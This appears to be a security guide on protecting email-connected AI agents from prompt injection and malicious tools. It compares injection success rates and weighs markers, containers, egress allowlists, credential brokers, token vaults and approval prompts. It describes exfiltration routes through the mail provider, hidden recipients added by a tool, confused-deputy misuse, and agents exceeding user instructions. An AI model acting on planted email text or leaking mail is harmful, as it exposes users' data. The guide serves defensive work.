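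The `--sanitize-content` option makes gog clean a message before the agent reads it. gog converts formatted email to plain text, removes scripts and styling, and replaces web addresses so the model can't follow or repeat the original links. In JSON output, it returns a reduced version of the message so that the original doesn't appear in another field. None of these steps removes malicious instructions written in the text, and text that the sender hid from the user with formatting may reach the model as plain text.

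OpenClaw adds its own markers to mail that arrives automatically, along with a warning to the model not to treat the email as system instructions or run commands mentioned in it. Clawdbot's *Gmail Pub/Sub* records this change, made on January 26, 2026.

There is little evidence that such markers help. gog's documentation describes the option but doesn't measure its effect. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's guidance for web developers, calls the general technique "spotlighting" and describes simple markers as appropriate only where the risk is low. An attacker who imitates the closing marker can make the rest of the email look like text from outside the email. The guidance is based on expert judgment rather than an experiment. A proper test would send the same attacks to the same model with and without the markers and compare how many succeeded.

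Like markers, Varonis's Strict instructions were text meant to make the model careful. They stopped the gift card scam but made no difference to the two serious leaks. Markers would probably have helped even less against "Dan", since the agent had already identified his message as an email. Markers take almost no effort to use and are worth turning on, but they shouldn't be a reason to give an agent more permissions.

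### How often attacks succeed

Model developers now publish results from prompt injection tests, though the rates depend heavily on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted every attack in a coding environment but did badly when it operated a computer through the screen. In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported figures for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card, based on tests in which the attacks adapted to the model's responses.

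PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models on realistic office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, with attacks planted in the material. The percentages it reports are all consistent with 210 attempts per model, which would mean 42 scenarios run five times each.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
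| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | Up to 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | About 210 | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | About 210 | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | About 210 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Grok 4.5 | Office tasks | About 210 | 91.4% (±4.0) |

In the third row, an attack counts as successful if it worked at least once in 200 attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% represents only five successes, so its exact rate is uncertain. PromptArmor sells security products and designed its attacks to work on the newest models, so its rates may be higher than a typical attacker would achieve. None of these settings is quite the same as summarizing a mailbox.

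Cross reports OpenAI figures in which GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model in the chat, but 97.13% robust against indirect injection, where the attack is in outside content such as an email. A single headline number can therefore mislead people who use agents with their email, because they need the indirect figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model.

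### Whether better models will solve the problem

Successful prompt injection may well become rare as models improve. Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.41% was about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.8's 2.09% in the same test. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a larger improvement. In a test with 19 scenarios, single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, versus about 18% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models so that OpenAI can find weaknesses and remove them through training before release.

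But a low attack success rate on one test may not carry over to new attacks. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, so those tests can no longer show much difference between models. PromptArmor then built new attacks and got 10% of them past Claude Fable 5.2.

Progress is also uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, but it also reports a regression. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model became worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste. Someone who pastes a suspicious email into the chat to ask about it may therefore be less safe than someone who lets a tool fetch it.

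Even a low success rate adds up over many hostile messages. If each message succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and 1,000 messages, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per hostile message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
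| 2.4% | 22% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

These are hostile messages, which most people receive far less often than ordinary mail. The attempts also aren't fully independent, because a model that rejects a trick once will often reject it again. If each attack on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success within 20 attempts would be 98%, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives about 10% after 100 attempts, but according to the notes, the result was still near zero.

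This makes the 63% too pessimistic for one person who receives many versions of the same trick. It helps less when an attacker sends one message to 1,000 people. At a 0.1% success rate, the attacker averages one success whether or not the attempts are independent. If the attempts are closely linked, most messages fail everywhere, but an occasional one works on nearly everybody who uses the same model.

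The success rate per message would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, to keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 independent messages. Testers would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that a model's rate was that low, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

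## Isolation, separate accounts and credential brokers

No model resists every hostile email, and no scanner catches every malicious skill. A careful user therefore also limits in advance what tools and agents can reach, to reduce the damage if one of them does something harmful.

Governments now recommend this approach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, tells organizations to isolate agents, restrict them to approved tools and versions, and replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the task ends. It also tells them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most mailboxes. For a list of threats, it refers readers to OWASP, a software security group that publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications. The guidance is expert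 advice and reports no tests, but researchers have tested a few of these defenses separately.

### Keeping the tool away from the user's files

A tool that runs under the user's own login can read everything the user can. There are several ways to run it somewhere else:

| Where the tool runs | What separates it from the user's files | What it can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| A second user account on the same computer | File permissions | The network, and files that every account may read |
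| A container | The operating system shows it only the folders the user shares | Those folders, the network, and any secrets the user passes in |
| A virtual machine | It has its own operating system | The same as a container |
| A separate computer | It has its own hardware | Every account the user logs in to there, and perhaps other devices on the home network |

A second user account is the cheapest option, and *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) recommends it for MCP servers that run locally. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with no sensitive data and with logins that only the agent uses. Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary workstation.

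Security writers disagree about how well containers isolate an agent. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw without getting hacked* calls them insufficient because programs sometimes break out, while TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates their isolation as high, the same as a virtual machine's. For a mail tool, the settings probably matter more than the choice between the two. Microsoft lists mistakes that can give a container control of the host computer, such as letting it write to the host's folders or use the Docker socket, the channel through which programs manage containers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends making files read-only by default and sharing no passwords or environment variables from the host.

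*AgentBound* (2025) automates much of this for MCP servers. Each server comes with a list of what it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves particular folders and sites, and the software runs the server in a container that can reach nothing else. In tests, it blocked attacks by malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. A language model wrote correct lists for about 81% of servers, so people still have to check them. AgentBound also installs the server before it turns on the network limits, so a malicious installation script could presumably contact its author, though it would have access to few of the user's files.

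A container protects the mailbox much less than the laptop, because a mail tool needs a way to log in. According to *Security*, a Nous Research manual page for the open-source agent Hermes, Hermes passes no secrets from the computer to its Docker container by default. But a skill can declare that it needs `google_token.json` and the file with the Google client's secret, and Hermes then makes both available inside the container. The skill can read the files but not change them, and a thief who has both can use the account from another computer.

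Hermes also stops checking for dangerous commands when it runs in a container, because those commands can't harm the computer outside. That makes sense for commands that delete files, but a container doesn't protect against commands that delete mail from a Google account or send it to a stranger.

### A second mailbox

The user can instead limit what the login gives access to. They open a new mail account, set a filter in their main mailbox to forward some incoming mail to it, and connect the agent only to the new account. DefectDojo recommends a similar setup, which it calls a "burner" identity.

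A thief who steals the new account's token can read the forwarded messages but not the previous ten years of mail, and can't send invoices from the user's real address. Password-reset links for the user's other accounts stay in the main mailbox unless the filter forwards them.

The filter can forward everything except certain messages, such as security alerts and mail from the bank, but the user will probably forget to exclude some. Or it can forward only mail from senders on a list, which blocks most hostile email but also blocks mail from every new customer.

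Forwarded mail is just as sensitive in a second mailbox, and copies accumulate there unless the user deletes them. An employer may also forbid forwarding work mail. No published test seems to measure how much damage this arrangement prevents, but it helps because the account contains so little. Setting it up also takes no programming.

### Limiting where data can go

A firewall or proxy outside the program enforces an egress allowlist (the list of network destinations the program may contact), so the model's output can't override the list.

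Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared an allowlist with defenses that rely on the model. They put a secret key in an agent's context and asked it to summarize a web page. Text in the page told the agent to send the key to an outside address. They ran each defense 30 times:

| Defense | Runs in which the agent tried to send the key | Runs in which the key got out |
|---|---|---|
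| None | 30 | 30 |
| Markers around text from outside | 30 | 30 |
| Instructions to treat web content as data | 20 | 20 |
| Markers and instructions | 17 | 17 |
| Egress allowlist | 30 | 0 |

The second row is also one of the few tests of markers like those gog puts around email, and on their own the markers made no difference. The agent used a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and newer models would probably resist more often. The allowlist result depends much less on the model, because the firewall blocks the request even if the agent is fooled.

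Lan and colleagues also had the agent split the key into four pieces and send each one separately. This can defeat a filter that scans outgoing traffic for a complete key, but not an allowlist, which checks only the destination.

But the attackers in the test used an address that was obviously not on the list. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could send data through a trusted site that they have hacked or that redirects visitors elsewhere. The test also covered only web requests, and data can leave in other ways, such as inside the lookups that computers use to find a site's address.

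### Why permission to contact Google is enough

An allowlist leaves a large gap for mail tools, because they have to be able to contact the mail provider. Suppose the allowlist for a Gmail tool contains only Google's servers. The tool reads messages over an encrypted connection to Google, and it can use the same kind of connection to the same server to email the whole inbox to a thief. The firewall permits both, and Google delivers the stolen mail. The postmark-mcp tool sent its hidden copies through Postmark in the same way.

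A read-only scope blocks this route because Google won't send mail with that token. It doesn't stop a malicious tool that carries the attacker's own token. The tool could read the user's mail with the user's token, then use the attacker's to save the text as a draft in the attacker's Gmail account. Google also serves Calendar and Drive from a shared address, so a rule that permits reading a calendar may permit uploading a file to someone else's Drive. None of the documented cases used this method, but it requires no special skill.

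To close this gap, something has to look inside the requests and control which token they carry.

### What a credential broker does

A credential broker is a separate service that holds the account's secret and makes the calls itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, uses a simple version. The agent sends its request to a small program next to it, which adds the secret key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the response. With a mailbox, a call could work like this:

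1. The agent asks the broker for today's messages. The request contains no token, because the agent doesn't have one.
2. The broker compares the request with its policy. The policy might allow reading up to 100 messages from the last 24 hours and forbid everything else.
3. If the policy allows the request, the broker uses its stored refresh token to get an access token from Google, and fetches the messages.
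4. The broker returns the text of the messages to the agent and keeps both tokens.
5. It records the request in a log that the agent can't edit.

The broker's policy can be much narrower than a scope. Google offers no scope for reading only today's mail or for writing drafts without being able to send them, but a broker can enforce both limits. Unlike gog's command limits, the broker's rules don't depend on the agent choosing the restricted program, because no other program available to the agent has the token.

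A credential broker works only if the agent can't read the broker's files or memory, so the broker needs its own user account, container or machine. The tool and the agent also shouldn't be able to reach Google directly. If all their network traffic has to go through the broker, a malicious tool can't use an attacker's token to upload the user's mail to another Google account.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that gives an agent permission for a narrow action and prevents it from passing that permission on. The paper presents a plan for testing the prototype against prompt injection and tool misuse, so it is too early to say how well it works. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), most agent software still handles secrets ad hoc.

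Companies also sell hosted intermediaries for mail. Nylas, for example, lets a customer tie an agent's key to a single mail account and restrict what the agent may do there. In its manual, Nylas recommends read-only access for an agent that summarizes an inbox. It also offers a log of allowed and refused requests. The customer gets these controls without building them, but has to trust one more company that can access many people's mail, as Context.ai's users did.

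### Token vaults

A token vault also stores the refresh token, but it gives out short-lived access tokens instead of making the calls itself. In a tutorial by Auth0 (2026), an agent checks expense reports and emails the employee from the manager's Gmail account when a report lacks a receipt amount or a justification. The application's server requests a Gmail token from Auth0's vault, uses it to send the message and discards it, and the model receives only a short confirmation.

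The difference matters if the code that gets the token is malicious or leaks it:

| Arrangement | What the tool holds | What a thief who copies it can do | What a misled agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail tool | The refresh token and client details | Use the account from anywhere until the user revokes access | Anything the scopes allow |
| Token vault | A short-lived access token | Use the account from anywhere until the token expires, often in about an hour | Anything the scopes allow |
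| Credential broker | A connection to the broker | Make permitted requests while they can reach the broker | Anything the broker's policy allows |

A malicious tool can copy a lot of mail before a one-hour token expires, and it can then request another from the vault. A vault is still considerably safer than a refresh token in a plain file, because the tokens it issues expire quickly, so one found in an old log is useless.

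Brokers and vaults share the weakness in the table's last column. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth confirms that a token is valid and has the right scopes, but can't detect that an attacker has persuaded the agent to use it against the wrong target. Security researchers call such an agent a "confused deputy", because it has authority that the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

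In Auth0's example, the model fills in the recipient's address and the list of missing fields, and the tool puts both into an email. Neither the tool nor the server code in the tutorial checks that the address belongs to an employee or that the fields exist. An employee could write in an expense report that the agent should email a certain outside address and list the other employees' expenses as "missing fields". If the model complied, the vault would supply a valid token and Gmail would send the message, so the attack would work without a stolen credential.

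The tutorial is meant to show how to use a vault, and a developer could easily add a check on recipients. But the developer has to anticipate this kind of misuse when writing the policy, and some misuse looks exactly like the real task. A broker that lets an agent reply to customers can't easily distinguish a helpful reply from one that contains another customer's order.

### Asking a person before sending

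Human approval is meant to catch what the policy misses. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, including sending data out over the network. It adds that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

Permission prompts protect users less if people stop reading them, and there is good evidence that they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

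These testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with a real mailbox. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this figure proves little by itself because most commands are harmless.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

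People also approve actions that go beyond their instructions, even after reading the requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. Twelve of the 34 people in this group let the agent read private messages, which no task required.

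Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Each person in another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when the agent asked. A "never" rule works without further attention, but people seldom chose one.

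### What an approval prompt has to show

A permission prompt can be accurate without showing the user the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

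Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers such requests, with 20 people using each of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
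| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better prompts seem to help a lot, but even with the best one, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The better prompts also took twice as long to read, which people may tolerate for three emails a day but not for 200 commands.

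Software that tracked where each file's contents came from did better than the volunteers, though on different tests. When it blocked suspicious actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

For mail, it makes sense to ask for approval only when a message is about to be sent, and to show the full text, the attachments and every recipient, including BCC. The approval should come after any tool can still change the message, because postmark-mcp added its hidden recipient after the user had approved. If the agent saves a draft and the user reads and sends it in Gmail, no third-party tool handles the message after the user has checked it.

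Asking the user for approval doesn't work when a summary is scheduled for seven in the morning, because nobody is there to answer. Hermes refuses dangerous commands in scheduled jobs by default for this reason, though users can change the setting. Such a job is safer if it can't send mail.

### Using the provider's own connector

Some account providers offer an assistant inside the mailbox or an official connector for other companies' agents. With either, the user doesn't have to trust an unknown tool author or a registry, and often doesn't have to keep an access token on their laptop. The provider's own assistant doesn't give any new company access to the mail, since the provider already has it. With a connector, the company that runs the agent still receives whatever the agent reads.

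A malicious email can still trigger harmful behavior in a provider's own AI product, as with the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the provider can fix such a flaw for all users at once.

In return, the user gives up some control and may not be able to choose the model, limit the assistant to certain messages or combine it with other services. For someone who only wants a daily summary and doesn't want to maintain containers, the provider's own assistant, found through the provider's site, is probably the best choice.

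### A daily summary from start to finish

Someone who prefers to use their own agent can combine most of these precautions. The following setup uses gog to summarize the day's mail and meetings. It has not been tested as a whole, but each part relies on a limit described above.

The user opens a second Google account with its own password and second factor. In the main mailbox, they create a filter that forwards mail from a list of known senders to the new account. They let the new account view events on their main calendar but not change them, and they set the calendar to hide invitations from unknown senders.

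The user creates a Google client for the new account and connects gog with read-only scopes for Gmail and Calendar, leaving out Drive and contacts. Publishing the client avoids the weekly login, and the longer-lived token is less of a worry because the account contains so little.

They install one recorded version of the gog tool, choosing a version that has been public for at least two weeks. They build it with the "readonly" profile and turn off automatic updates.

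In **the first container**, a short fixed script runs gog once a day. It fetches the last 24 hours of mail and that day's events and writes them to a text file in a shared folder. The container holds the token and can contact only the Google addresses that gog needs. It can't access any other folder on the computer.

The agent runs in the **second container**. It can read the text file but has no token, browser or shell, and it can contact only the model provider. The user's instructions, which fit on a page, are to summarize the messages, list the meetings and treat everything in the file as information.

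The agent's software saves the summary on the user's computer as plain text, so that no image or link in it can leak data. Emailing it would be more convenient but would require permission to send email.

The fixed script works like a very small broker because the agent gets the result of one action and can't request another. A hostile message that reaches the agent can distort the summary but has no obvious way to send anything out. Someone who steals the token can read the forwarded mail and the calendar, which may still be embarrassing.

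A malicious version of gog remains the weakest point. It could copy the forwarded mail to an attacker's Google account, because the network rule has to permit Google. A real broker that handled every request to Google could prevent this. Setting one up for a mailbox that contains only selected mail may not be worth the trouble. The model provider also receives the text every morning.

### Turning it off

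The user should write down how to undo all this before they need to. If they suspect a theft, they should revoke the token first:

1. Remove the client's access in the second account's Google settings, which revokes the token and any copies.
2. Delete the forwarding filter in the main mailbox and stop sharing the calendar.
3. Stop the daily job, and delete both containers and the folder they share.
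4. Cancel the key that the agent used for the model provider.
5. Delete the Google client and, if nothing else uses it, the second account.

After a theft, the user also has to change any password that the forwarded mail contained.

### What it costs

Someone who knows how containers work could probably set this up in an afternoon. Someone who doesn't may need a weekend, and might unknowingly make a mistake that defeats the isolation. Afterwards, the user still has to install security fixes by hand, add new senders to the filter and repair the network rule when Google changes an address. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration.

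The user also loses much of what makes an agent attractive. This one can't search old mail, draft a reply, accept an invitation or open a document in Drive, and it misses mail from anyone who isn't on the list. Restoring any of these functions also adds something that a bad tool or a hostile email could misuse.

People tend to switch off restrictions they find too tight, as the Claude Code figures suggest. A user who won't maintain two containers is better off with a smaller setup that they will keep. The second mailbox and read-only scopes are worth setting up first because they need little upkeep and still limit the damage if every protection on the laptop fails.
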